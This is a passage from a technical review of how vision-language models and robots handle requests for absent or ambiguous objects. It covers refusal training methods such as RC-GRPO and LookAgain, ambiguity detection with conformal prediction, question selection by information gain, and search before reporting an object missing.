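| Qwen3-VL-235B as judge, with the reasoning and the picture | 15.9% |

DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text, did almost as well as the judge that had the picture. This suggests that some of the false boxes occur because the model dismisses a mismatch it has already described in writing, since a text-only judge can catch that error but not one that requires looking at the picture.

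Even with the best judge, the model drew a box for about five in six queries for absent objects. The method also needs 16 long answers and 15 comparisons per request, which is too slow for most robots. When objects were present, reasoning raised the largest Qwen3-VL's accuracy on spatial descriptions from 49.7% to 73.7%, but lowered its accuracy on tiny or partly hidden objects from 54.0% to 45.0%.

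### Fine-tuning on a mix of present and absent queries

Li and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning. They took 30,000 phrases from RefCOCOg and created another 30,000 queries for absent objects by editing descriptions. From this pool they drew five training sets of 30,000 examples, each with a different share of absent queries, and trained a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on each set for three epochs. The table shows results for four of the five sets. The accuracies on GroundingME's present objects are calculated from its results by category.

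| Absent to present in training | RefCOCOg, present found | RefCOCOg, edited phrases rejected | GroundingME, present found | GroundingME, absent rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.2% | 30.5% | 38.8% | 0% |
| 1 to 8 | 90.4% | 83.5% | 32.8% | 3.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 33.0% | 11.4% |
| 1 to 1 | 86.8% | 94.8% | 31.5% | 16.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 83.1% | 97.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

Training with one query in nine describing an absent object is enough to raise the model's rejection rate on RefCOCOg by 53 points. The model also finds slightly more of the objects that are present. Very little of this improvement carries over to GroundingME, whose descriptions are typically about five times as long.

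The model that rejects the most absent queries on GroundingME, 27.9%, is also the least accurate on present objects, at 25.5%. The best accuracy after training, 33.0%, comes from a different training set, but the model trained on it rejects only 11.4% of absent queries. Training lowers overall accuracy on the benchmark in every row.

Learning to refuse may not explain all of the accuracy lost on present objects. The 1-to-8 set lowers accuracy by 6 points, although the model still rejects almost nothing on GroundingME. Training on short RefCOCOg phrases may itself make the model worse at long descriptions. A run on present queries alone would separate the two effects, which the five training sets can't do because they all contain absent queries.

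On GroundingME, fine-tuning has no clear advantage over asking a separate yes-or-no question. After fine-tuning on the 1-to-1 set, the model had a 16.4% rejection rate and lost 7.3 points on present objects. When Ma and colleagues asked the same model the question instead of fine-tuning it, it had a 16.9% rejection rate and lost 8.2 points. Fine-tuning is more attractive when the training phrases resemble the requests the robot will get, as the RefCOCOg columns show.

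### Why refusal is the easier lesson

Yang and colleagues found much worse over-refusal in August 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 present and 1,000 absent queries from FineCops-Ref, with "There are none." as the answer to every absent query. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rejection rate from 5.3% to 95.4%, but the share of present objects the model located fell from 73.6% to 30.1%.

The model can improve its training score most quickly by learning to refuse, because the correct refusal is the same sentence every time. To give a correct box, it must find the object and write coordinates that differ in every example. Ordinary fine-tuning also scores the answer token by token, so it penalises a box that is slightly off even if the box would count as correct in a test.

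Grading whole answers removes the problem with coordinates but still favours refusal. Suppose a right box and a right "none" each earn 1, and every other answer earns 0. Let q be the probability that the object is present, given what the model has extracted from the picture, and let h be the chance that its box is right if so. A box earns qh on average and "none" earns 1 − q, so "none" earns more when

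q < 1 ÷ (1 + h)

If h is 0.736, the model does best by refusing whenever q is below 0.58, even though some of the objects it refuses are more likely present than absent. For an object that is hard to locate, with h at 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.77.

Changing the mix of examples helped only a little. Fine-tuning with two queries for present objects to every one for an absent object gave 40.5% recall and a 90.0% rejection rate.

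The fine-tuned model also hadn't learned to recognize absent objects in general. On gRefCOCO, whose phrases come from another source, it rejected only 12.8% of queries for absent objects. It may have learned to answer "none" to phrases in FineCops-Ref's style, whether or not the object was there, which would explain both results.

### How RC-GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers. The model writes a group of answers to each training query, eight in this case, and the software gives each answer a reward r. The answer's advantage is

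A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the query. This happens when the queried object is absent and all eight answers give a box.

Yang and colleagues adapted this method to refusal and called the result refusal-calibrated GRPO, or RC-GRPO. It works in two stages, each lasting 500 steps. In the first stage:

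1. The model writes its eight answers. If none of them is a refusal, the software forces the model to write "There are none." and includes that answer in the group.
2. For a present query, a box earns 1 if its IoU with the correct box is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A refusal earns −1.
3. For an absent query, a refusal earns 1 and a box earns 0.
4. The software computes the advantages and multiplies those for absent queries by a factor α, which is normally 0.5.

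The table applies these rules to two invented groups of eight answers.

| Query | Answers | Reward | Advantage | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 right boxes | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Present | 2 wrong boxes | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Present | 1 "none" | −1 | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| Absent | 1 "none" | 1 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| Absent | 7 boxes | 0 | −0.38 | −0.19 |

Answering "none" when the object is present now has the advantage with the largest magnitude, so training strongly discourages it. Without the penalty and the scaling, a correct refusal would have the largest.

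In the second stage, the prompt also asks for a brief reason why the object doesn't exist. Because FineCops-Ref makes its absent queries by changing true descriptions, the software has a record of the false detail and the true one it replaced. The reward for a correct refusal becomes

0.2 + 0.5 × (1 if the reason contains the false detail) + 0.3 × (1 if it contains the true detail)

If the query is "the blue mug behind the kettle" but the mug is in front of the kettle, a bare refusal gets a reward of 0.2, while a refusal that adds "the mug is in front of the kettle, not behind it" gets the full reward of 1. When the queried object is present, a box whose IoU with the correct box is below 0.5 now gets that IoU as a partial reward.

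After both stages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B located 69.6% of the present objects and rejected 61.1% of the queries for absent ones. Its recall was 4 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and its rejection rate was about 56 points higher.

### Which parts make the difference

Yang and colleagues removed one part of the first stage at a time.

| Version of the first stage | Recall | Rejection rate |
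|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.0% | 59.5% |
| Without forced refusals | 68.0% | 58.4% |
| Without the −1 penalty | 63.5% | 69.9% |
| Without scaling | 60.9% | 74.5% |
| Plain GRPO, without any of the three | 56.9% | 80.0% |

Removing the forced refusals lowers each measure by only about a point, and plain GRPO reaches the highest rejection rate in the table. The argument that forced refusals are essential is that plain GRPO stalls when the model never answers "none", but the untrained model already gives that answer to 5.3% of queries for absent objects. If each sampled answer had that chance of being a refusal, about 35% of groups would contain at least one, which is apparently enough for learning to start. Forcing a refusal might matter more for a model whose initial refusal rate is closer to zero.

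The penalty and the scaling have much larger effects, and they mainly move the model between finding and refusing. Adding them to the earlier calculation, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, "none" earns more than a box when

q < α ÷ (1 + α + h)

The limits below use h = 0.736, and the results are from complete first-stage runs.

| α | Refuse when q is below | Recall | Rejection rate |
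|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 73.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 69.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 62.7% | 70.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 60.9% | 74.5% |

The factor α behaves much like a confidence threshold, except that changing it requires retraining the model. Yang and colleagues call 0.5 a universal safe default that needs no tuning for each dataset. That setting suits a particular balance between missed objects and false detections, and a developer who weighs those errors differently should compare several values. At 0.2, the model rejects nearly four times as many absent queries as before training and loses no recall.

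Training on 5,000 examples instead of 2,000 didn't improve both measures either. The rejection rate rose to 69.5%, but recall fell to 64.2%.

Asking for reasons added 0.6 points of recall and 1.6 points of rejection on FineCops-Ref, and about 4 points of rejection on gRefCOCO's validation set. Some of this gain may come from the extra 500 training steps. The reward depends only on whether certain words appear, so a model could in principle earn it with a stock phrase. But in a check of 200 refusals, human raters scored the model's reasons 3.71 out of 5 for agreement with the picture, compared with 2.90 for the fine-tuned model's.

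### A better model or a different balance

Yang and colleagues rank their training methods by joint accuracy, but the ranking changes with the share of absent queries, a. With recall R and rejection rate S, the score is

(1 − a)R + aS

On FineCops-Ref, a is 0.25. The last column of the table recalculates the score for equal numbers of present and absent queries.

| Training method | Recall | Rejection rate | Score, a quarter absent | Score, half absent |
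|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| Fine-tuning with unlikelihood | 69.8% | 47.6% | 64.3 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 47.7% | 89.7% | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4 | 65.4 |

Unlikelihood training adds a loss that makes "none" less probable when the object is in the image. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

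RC-GRPO scores best when a quarter of the queries name absent objects. When half do, plain GRPO, DPO and the two-step method all score higher. According to the formula, DPO beats RC-GRPO when more than 39% of queries name absent objects, and plain GRPO beats it when more than 40% do. When fewer than about 7% do, the untrained model beats RC-GRPO.

Candidate-region selection, in which a VLM picks one of a detector's boxes or "none", would do even better if half the queries were for absent objects. Retrained on the same data, it rejects 79.5% of FineCops-Ref's queries for absent objects and scores 66.5, which implies a recall of about 62%. With an equal split, it would score about 71. On gRefCOCO's validation set, however, RC-GRPO scores 64.9 and candidate-region selection 54.9, so the ranking also depends on the kind of query.

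When the object is present, these scores also count drawing a wrong box and wrongly answering "none" as the same failure. A developer comparing trained models needs separate counts of these two errors, as when choosing a threshold.

The results also depend on the starting model. RC-GRPO raised the rejection rate of Qwen3-VL-4B on FineCops-Ref from 58.3% to 71.3%, and recall appears to have risen slightly, from about 65% to 67%. On MiniCPM-V-4.6, it raised the rejection rate from 1.0% to 53.8% but lowered recall from 61.8% to 52.8%. If present and absent queries were equally common, ordinary fine-tuning would outperform RC-GRPO on that model, 58.3 to 53.3.

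Training a model on its own mistakes can also backfire. In the DPO run in the table, the less-preferred answer for a present object was "none". When Yang and colleagues used the model's own wrong boxes instead, recall fell to 0.6%. They suspect that DPO lowered the probability of writing any box, because the less-preferred answer was now a box for both present and absent objects. Measuring recall during training would reveal such a drop early.

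General tests can't replace measuring directly how often a model declines to return a box. RC-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL's rejection rate for boxes from 5.3% to 61.1%, but its POPE score barely changed, from 83.6 to 83.7.

### Newer models still need the training

A newer VLM doesn't necessarily reject absent queries more often. In *Mixture-of-Thought-Tokens*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3-VL. On HumanRef, which uses descriptions of people, the 9B version rejected 10.8% of absent queries and the 27B version 13.4%, compared with 47.9% for the older Qwen3-VL-8B. On PR-Bench, which has 1,000 absent queries, Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11.9% and Qwen3-VL-8B 16.2%, although the newer model was more accurate on present objects.

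Gao and colleagues also trained their own model, Motto, starting from the small Qwen3-VL-2B. Their training data combined ordinary detection and grounding datasets with gRefCOCO and HumanRef, which include queries whose target is absent from the image. Motto uses a small decoder to turn the VLM's internal states into boxes with confidence scores, rather than writing coordinates as text. Training lowers the scores of the 20 highest-scoring wrong boxes.

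| Test | Qwen3-VL-2B | Motto |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCOg, present found | 84.9% | 93.1% |
| Ref-L4, present found | 85.4% | 92.5% |
| gRefCOCO, absent rejected | 25.1% | 58.0% |

Motto's rejection rate on PR-Bench is 46.9%, about four times that of Qwen3.5-9B. A model can evidently learn both to refuse and to locate objects if its training includes a large and varied set of queries for objects that are present. Gao and colleagues changed both the data and the design, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Reasoning made little difference to refusal in a smaller training run, where Motto rejected 46.7% of PR-Bench's absent queries without reasoning steps and 45.8% when it always used them.

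### Refusing to click

Software agents face the same trade-off when an instruction names a button that isn't on the screen. Several models built to locate screen elements, including GTA1, OpenCUA and Holo1.5, refuse none of the impossible requests in VenusBench-GD. In *LookAgain*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B to answer in a single step. Training without refusal examples raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, from 47.1% to 55.7%. Training with them raised it only to 47.6%. They attribute the difference to the model wrongly refusing ordinary requests.

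LookAgain, their alternative, lets the model examine its answer before it commits:

1. The model proposes a box. The software marks its centre with a red dot and returns a crop of 512 by 512 pixels around it.
2. The model examines the crop and either proposes another box or stops.
3. If it stops with "success", the last box becomes the click. If it stops with "failed", there is no click.

The model needs training to use the procedure well. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-VL-8B without training, accuracy fell because the model replaced right answers with wrong ones. They first fine-tuned the model on examples written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping only those that ended in a correct click. They added refusals in a later GRPO stage, which rewarded correct clicks and correct refusals. With this order, the model isn't trained to imitate a fixed refusal sentence, which caused the worst over-refusal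 in the FineCops-Ref experiments.

The trained model reached 60.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. On VenusBench-GD, its accuracy on possible requests rose from 62.3% to 69.7%, and its refusal rate for impossible ones rose from 57.3% to 70.6%. The gain carried over to a newer base model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 59.2% on all of VenusBench-GD before training, 61.8% after single-step training with refusals, and 72.1% with LookAgain.

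On another benchmark, OSWorld-G, the 8B version of LookAgain refused 57.4% of the impossible requests and the 32B version only 50.0%. An agent built on either version would still click on something for more than 40% of those requests.

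## When several objects fit the description

Presence scores, yes-or-no questions and refusal training all deal with whether the requested object is in the picture. If someone asks a robot for "the red mug" and there are two red mugs on the counter, the correct answer is that the object is present, but that doesn't determine which mug the robot should fetch. SAM 3's presence score can't identify the intended mug, and a verifier that checks each box separately should accept both.

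Software that keeps only the highest-scoring box hides the ambiguity. If the detector scores the left mug 0.62 and the right mug 0.58, the software returns the left one, and nothing in its output shows that there was another. If the person is equally likely to want either, the robot brings the wrong mug half the time. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs that plan robot actions. They withheld action on 2.6% of instructions that fitted several objects, compared with 41.3% of those that named a missing object.

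### What the person is asking for

Small differences in wording change the right response.

| Request | In the picture | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the mugs" | Two mugs | Both boxes, no question |
| "Bring me a mug" | Two mugs | Either box, no question |
| "Bring me the mug" | Two mugs | A question, unless the context settles it |
| "Bring me the mouse" | A toy animal and a computer mouse | A question about the meaning, unless the context settles it |

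A detector returns every match for "mug" in the first three cases. If the software shortens the request to that noun before calling the detector, it loses the article and the plural, so it first needs to record whether the person wants one particular object, any one of them or all of them.

VLMs notice some kinds of ambiguity much more easily than others. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 Japanese instructions, 232 of them ambiguous, for pictures taken from a robot's viewpoint. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B each picture with its instruction and asked whether the instruction was ambiguous.

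| Source of the ambiguity | Example | Ambiguous cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | "Pass me the mug" | 33% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | "Pass me the white object" | 55% |
| A pronoun | "Put it on the table" | 97% |
| An object left unsaid, as Japanese allows | "Pass" | 100% |

The model can tell from the words alone that an instruction uses a pronoun or leaves out the object, but it has to check the picture for a second mug. Just asking a VLM whether a request is ambiguous would therefore miss about two thirds of the scenes with several mugs. Tests of this ability also need to include unambiguous instructions, because a model can catch every ambiguous one by labelling all instructions ambiguous, as another model, EvoVLM-JP, did.

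### How SAM 3 handles phrases with two meanings

A word like "mouse" causes trouble during training because some annotators outline the animal and others the computer accessory. Carion and colleagues explain that if the labels are split evenly, a model minimises its loss by returning both readings with 50% confidence in each. Early versions of SAM 3 tended to return several conflicting readings, sometimes with overlapping outlines.

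One method adds an "ambiguity head" with two sub-networks, called experts, that score the candidates separately. Training updates only the expert with the lower loss on each example, so each expert comes to specialise in one reading of the description. A classifier then predicts which expert to use for a new picture. The method reduced overlapping outlines by 15%.

The head gives users a cleaner result, but it discards the other reading without showing it to them. A robot needs that reading to ask which one the user meant. One solution is to have a language model list the common meanings of the noun, then query the detector for each one separately, such as "computer mouse" and "toy mouse." The robot has to ask only if more than one meaning produces a box. The head also can't choose between two red mugs, since both fit the same reading.

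### Four ways to detect a tie

The table shows four methods applied to the mugs with scores of 0.62 and 0.58. The limits are invented, and the third row is for a VLM assumed to choose each mug with probability proportional to its score.

| Method | Calculation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes above the threshold | Two boxes at 0.35, one at 0.60 | Asks at 0.35, fetches the left mug at 0.60 |
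| Measure the gap between the top two scores | 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04, under a limit of 0.10 | Asks |
| Get five answers from a VLM | All five agree 6% of the time | Asks 94% of the time |
| Build a conformal prediction set | Shares of 0.52 and 0.48, both above a cut-off of 0.30 | Asks |

Counting boxes is the most direct method, but the software has to remove duplicates first, since a detector may draw two boxes around one mug. The usual rule deletes the lower-scoring of two boxes that overlap heavily, which can remove a real candidate if one mug stands partly behind the other. A false detection adds a candidate, so if a blue mug is mistaken for a red one with a score of 0.40 and there is only one red mug, the robot asks a needless question. Verifying each box before counting should prevent many of these questions.

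VLMs that write their boxes as text mainly fail by listing too few objects. Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino (2026), in *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, asked 18 VLMs to box every object that a person might mean, given the conversation so far. Their benchmark, CandVG, has 2,284 cases in which several objects remain possible. The best models, two versions of GPT-5.6, had an average F1 score of 0.649, while pairs of human annotators agreed at about 0.94. Recall was consistently lower than precision, so the models missed possible objects more often than they boxed wrong ones. If a VLM lists only one of the two mugs, the count is one, so the robot doesn't ask which mug the person means.

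A model that is good at finding a single object may still miss candidates when several fit the description. Qwen3.5-27B was the most accurate model once the conversation had identified the object, at 81.9%, but its F1 score on the ambiguous cases was only 0.441. It tended to settle on too few candidates from the first turn. Inadumi and colleagues prompted models to identify the kind of object, list every plausible one, and then remove those that the conversation ruled out. This raised recall by 0.09 for Qwen3.5-27B and by 0.10 for Qwen3-VL-32B, but lowered it by 0.04 for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

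The score gap reveals the ambiguity between the two mugs because their scores are close. If the right mug were in shadow and scored 0.45, the gap would be 0.17 and the robot would fetch the left one without asking, even though both still fit the request. A small gap can also occur when nothing fits, as with two bowls scoring 0.12 and 0.10, so the software has to apply the confidence threshold first. Normalising the scores doesn't solve this. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026), a paper on image search, warns that the top candidate's share of the probability doesn't show whether the query is specific enough.

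**Repeated answers** can reveal ambiguity when a model gives no scores. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier system that reorders the objects in a written scene description and treats a request as ambiguous if the language model then chooses a different action. This fails when the model consistently prefers one of the matching objects. If a VLM choosing between two matching mugs picks the left one 90% of the time, five independent answers all agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 59%, so the robot usually misses the ambiguity. Rephrasing the request can also change the answer when only one object fits, which makes a clear request look ambiguous.

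Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, object more generally that any confidence measure taken from a VLM inherits the VLM's biases. They still found repeated answers useful for ranking right boxes above wrong ones on RefCOCO. But every RefCOCO phrase has exactly one referent, so we can't infer much from this result about phrases that fit several objects.

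None of these methods can distinguish a tie from doubt about a single object. Scores of 0.62 and 0.58 could also come from a red mug and a burgundy one. Asking a VLM about each box separately can help. The robot should ask which mug the person wants if the VLM accepts both, but may not need to if it accepts only one.

### KnowNo and its successors

The fourth method became well known through KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, describe how it works:

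1. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, and proposes several actions.
2. The software takes the model's probability for each action.
3. It keeps every action that passes a cut-off. Conformal calibration sets the cut-off so that the kept set includes the right action with a chosen probability.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person.

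Dividing each mug's score by the total of 1.20 gives shares of 0.52 and 0.48. A cut-off of 0.30 keeps both mugs, so the robot asks which one to fetch. A cut-off of 0.50 keeps only the left one, and the robot fetches it.

The conformal guarantee doesn't rule out the second result. Suppose a robot always picks correctly when one object fits, and a fifth of its requests are ties between two objects. If it guesses at every tie, it is right for 80% + 10% = 90% of all requests, so it meets a 90% target without asking any questions. To prevent this, a developer can calibrate a second cut-off on ambiguous requests alone and use the lower of the two for every request, though the robot will then ask more often when only one object fits.

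*Introspective Planning* (2024) gives one example in which KnowNo acts when it should ask and another in which it asks too much, both with a target success rate of 85%. The paper's own method has the language model explain which options are valid before it assigns probabilities, which gives more precise sets in these examples. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) applies the same rule to rooms, and asks the person for more detail when several match a description.

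Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to VLMs that don't expose probabilities. For each image region, their software looks up similar labelled examples and uses them to estimate how reliable the VLM's answer is. It compares examples by wording, appearance, and distance in CLIP's shared space for text and images. Each distance d gives a weight of exp(−10d), and the software multiplies the three weights, so an example at a distance of 0.1 on all three measures counts exp(−3) ≈ 5% as much as an exact match.

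On RoboRefIt, a dataset of robot scenes, they simulated a user who confirms or rejects candidates. Their method found targets more accurately than KnowNo or relying on a VLM's stated confidence, at every limit on the number of questions. They also ran 70 trials on a real Fetch robot with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". Versions that estimated uncertainty succeeded significantly more often than GPT-5.1 alone. Giving GPT-5.1 the same perception software didn't help, which suggests that it failed mainly because it committed too early. The robot could also move objects out of the way, so the trials don't show how much the questions contributed.

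### When the robot can find the answer itself

The earlier conversation may already make clear which mug is meant. When Cecchinato and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the preceding dialogue, its accuracy rose from 24% to 84% on instructions that omitted the object and from 21% to 64% on those that used a pronoun. It rose only from 55% to 62% on instructions that could refer to several objects of the same kind. A perfect score wasn't possible, because the dialogue didn't resolve the ambiguity in about a quarter of the ambiguous instructions.

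This gain came from the content of the dialogue. Replacing the dialogue with irrelevant talk removed almost all of the gain, while shuffling the turns made little difference. Keeping only the last two turns preserved most of the gain, much more than keeping only the first two, so a robot with limited memory should keep the most recent turns.

Gestures can help too. *MIGU* (2026) combines the words with a pointing gesture to estimate where the target is, and asks a yes-or-no question only when the expected gain is large enough to justify asking. *Take That for Me* (2025) asks only after it has tried and failed to identify the object from context.

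Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, separate cases where the robot hasn't seen enough from cases where only the person knows the answer. If someone asks for the mug with a particular name on it and the names on both mugs face away from the camera, the robot can move and read them. But it has to ask when both mugs are in full view and the choice depends on which one the person prefers.

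An experiment compared four methods in nine real scenes, with one trial per method in each scene. A robot with a camera on its arm resolved scenes with hidden surfaces and small print by looking from another angle. Robots that only asked questions also found the right object in these scenes, but needed the person's help. When the requested object was outside the first view, a robot couldn't find it by asking about the visible objects. Looking first also improved the questions, because the robot could refer to medicines by name instead of describing their packaging. Nine scenes are too few to estimate success rates, but they illustrate both kinds of problem.

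### Choosing the question

A good question separates the candidates. Information gain measures how well it does this:

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

H(C) is the entropy of the candidate set, which measures the uncertainty about which object the person wants. H(C | a) is the uncertainty expected to remain after the person answers a question about attribute a. For N equally likely candidates, H(C) is log₂ N bits.

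Suppose there are four red mugs, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Two are large and two are small. Two are plain, one is striped and one has a name on it.

| Question about | Mugs left after the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Always four | 0 bits |
| Size | Always two | 1 bit |
| Decoration | Two half of the time, one otherwise | 1.5 bits |

The robot should ask about the decoration. With only two mugs, asking about any attribute that differs between them gains the full 1 bit of information, so the choice depends on which question is easier to answer.

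Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at pictures of objects, close them and rank the objects' attributes by how memorable and useful they were. For cups, colour came first with a mean rank of 1.45, followed by illustrations or patterns at 2.03 and shape at 2.05. Size came last at 4.51, as it did for all six types of object. If two red mugs differ in both pattern and size, the robot should ask about the pattern.

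They then compared three ways to choose a question, using pictures from a collection of 120 scenes. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the questions and used people's answers to locate the object.

| How the system chose the question | Right object after one answer | Mean rank for ease of answering (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini wrote it freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Gemini chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
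| Information gain, with people's ranking to break ties | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The free questions tended to be long and mix several attributes. Choosing by information gain clearly helped, but the experiment had no version without the human ranking, so it doesn't show how much the ranking added. The scenes were also favourable, since one good question could always identify the target and the researchers excluded objects that Gemini had failed to detect.

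The list of attributes didn't include position, so every attribute on it would have a gain of zero for two identical mugs. The robot would have to ask about position instead, preferably using a landmark ("the one next to the kettle?"), because the person's left may be the robot's right.

### How many questions to ask

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, put a price on questions. In their shopping dialogues, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and each question costs 0.1, with a limit of three. If the likeliest object has probability p, answering at once earns 2p − 1 on average. Asking one question that settles the matter earns 0.9. The question is worthwhile when

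2p − 1 < 0.9, or p < 0.95

For the two mugs, p is 0.52, so guessing scores about 0.03 and asking scores 0.9. However, the penalty for asking is an assumption, and the "user" is a script that always answers correctly. A developer needs to test real users' patience separately.

The calculation changes if the objects are interchangeable. Let v be the chance that the person cares which of two equally likely mugs they get. Guessing earns 1 when they don't care and an average of 0 when they do, so it earns 1 − v on average. The robot should guess when v is below 0.1, as it may be for two identical clean mugs, but not if one has someone's coffee in it. A KnowNo-style system also has to allow for interchangeable objects, or it will ask about every pair of them. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this by calibrating on the highest-scoring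 acceptable choice instead of a single right one.

Few references need a long exchange. Of the 2,483 in the test set, 1,701 were clear. Among the other 782, one well-chosen question was enough for 70%, and another 24% needed two. These counts are optimistic because the program that chose the questions had access to the answer.

Before it was trained on examples of when to ask a question, the language model Qwen2.5-7B asked one in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its prompt didn't include an instruction to identify the object, and many of its questions were offers to add something to the shopping cart. After the training, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one.

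This is easier than it sounds because the model received a list of the possible objects, and in clear cases the list had only one entry. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained a small network to choose between asking and answering, and over 99% of its decisions followed a rule that a developer could write in one line of code: ask while more than one candidate remains. A robot has to make the list from an image, which is harder. Even the best VLMs on CandVG leave out objects that the person might mean.

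## Acting on the verdict: proceed, look again, ask or stop

After a robot has detected, verified and counted its candidates, it must choose whether to fetch the object, look again, ask the person, or stop and report that it found nothing. Stopping is the hardest to get right, because an object missing from a photograph of the counter may still be elsewhere in the kitchen.

### The decision procedure

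| What the checks show | Action |
|---|---|
| A candidate is too small, too distant or too well hidden to judge | Look again from a better position |
| One candidate passes | Proceed, after a last check from close up |
| Several candidates pass, and the person wants a particular one | Ask, unless the context settles it |
| Nothing passes, and parts of the place are still unseen | Look elsewhere in the same place |
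| Nothing passes, and the robot has searched the place | Stop, report "not found" and mention any near match |
| The time limit runs out | Stop and report an unfinished search |

The software should work through these rows in order. Suppose one red mug is in plain view and something red is half hidden behind the bread. If the robot counts candidates before looking behind the bread, it finds one mug and fetches it, though the person may have meant the hidden object. A request for "a mug" doesn't need this precaution.

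Without the time limit, strict checks can keep a search going forever. *RPT* (2026), which describes robots searching for a bag and a trash bin, warns that the detector may never confirm the target if the threshold is too high or the confirmation period too long.

### "Not in this image" and "not in this place"

To say that the mug isn't in the kitchen, the robot needs a record of where it has looked. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the mug is in the kitchen. Let C be the share of its possible locations that the camera has covered, and R the chance of recognising the mug when it is in view. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the mug is there anyway is

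p(1 − CR) ÷ (1 − pCR)

If p = 0.5 and R = 0.855, the recall of the invented detector with a verifier, the probability that the object is present is still 36% after the robot has covered half of the locations. At 95% coverage it falls to 16%, and lowering it further depends mostly on better recall or a second look.

In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots search a room properly before they report an object missing. They took instructions that send a robot to an object in a particular room, and had a language model replace the object with a plausible one that the room doesn't contain. The original and edited instructions have the same building, starting point and room. The robot has to reach the room, search it and answer "found" or "not found". The main test has 718 such pairs, in buildings not used in training.

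The last column below is the second result divided by the first, which shows how often each system decided correctly once it had reached the room.

| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct once there |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, a trained navigator | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| NavGPT, a language model reading captions | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% |
| MapGPT, a language model with a map | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
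| Gemini 2.0 Flash, choosing among marked positions | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |

Su and colleagues' system, ROAM, uses a trained navigator to reach the room and a language model to search it. It has the best overall results, mainly because it reaches the room more often. After reaching the room, none of these systems does much better than a robot that always gives the same answer, which would be right about 50% of the time because half of the instructions name an absent object.

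When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly reported a present object as missing, 55.7% of the errors came from failing to reach the right room, 31.0% from failing to recognise the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search. A simple software rule could prevent the largest group of errors by blocking the answer "not found" until the robot is inside the named room and its camera has covered an agreed share of the surfaces.

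Exploration also needs an upper limit, since a robot can wander. The benchmark's main score multiplies four things: whether the robot reached the room, whether it decided correctly, the share of the room's objects it saw, and a factor for the length of its search. This factor is the smaller of p/ℓ and ℓ/p, where p is the length of the robot's search and ℓ is the length of a reference search, so exploring half or twice as far as the reference halves the score. ROAM scores 6.1 out of 100 with GPT-3.5 and 5.6 with GPT-4o, which decides correctly more often but searches more than twice as far.

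People often send robots to the wrong place. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered an object's location in about one in seven trials. A robot that doesn't find an object in the kitchen should therefore offer to search the living room. Their own system stops instead, and they leave recovery to future work.

### Searching a robot's memory

A robot that has already toured a home can search its stored pictures before it moves. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, compared nine ways to do this. In eight of them, the system first retrieves the five stored frames that best match the query. It compares the query either with the frames themselves, using CLIP, or with captions that the VLM Gemma 3 wrote in advance. It then chooses a frame in one of four ways:

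1. It takes the top result, so it can never answer "absent".
2. A language model, again Gemma 3, reads the captions and picks a frame or rejects them all.
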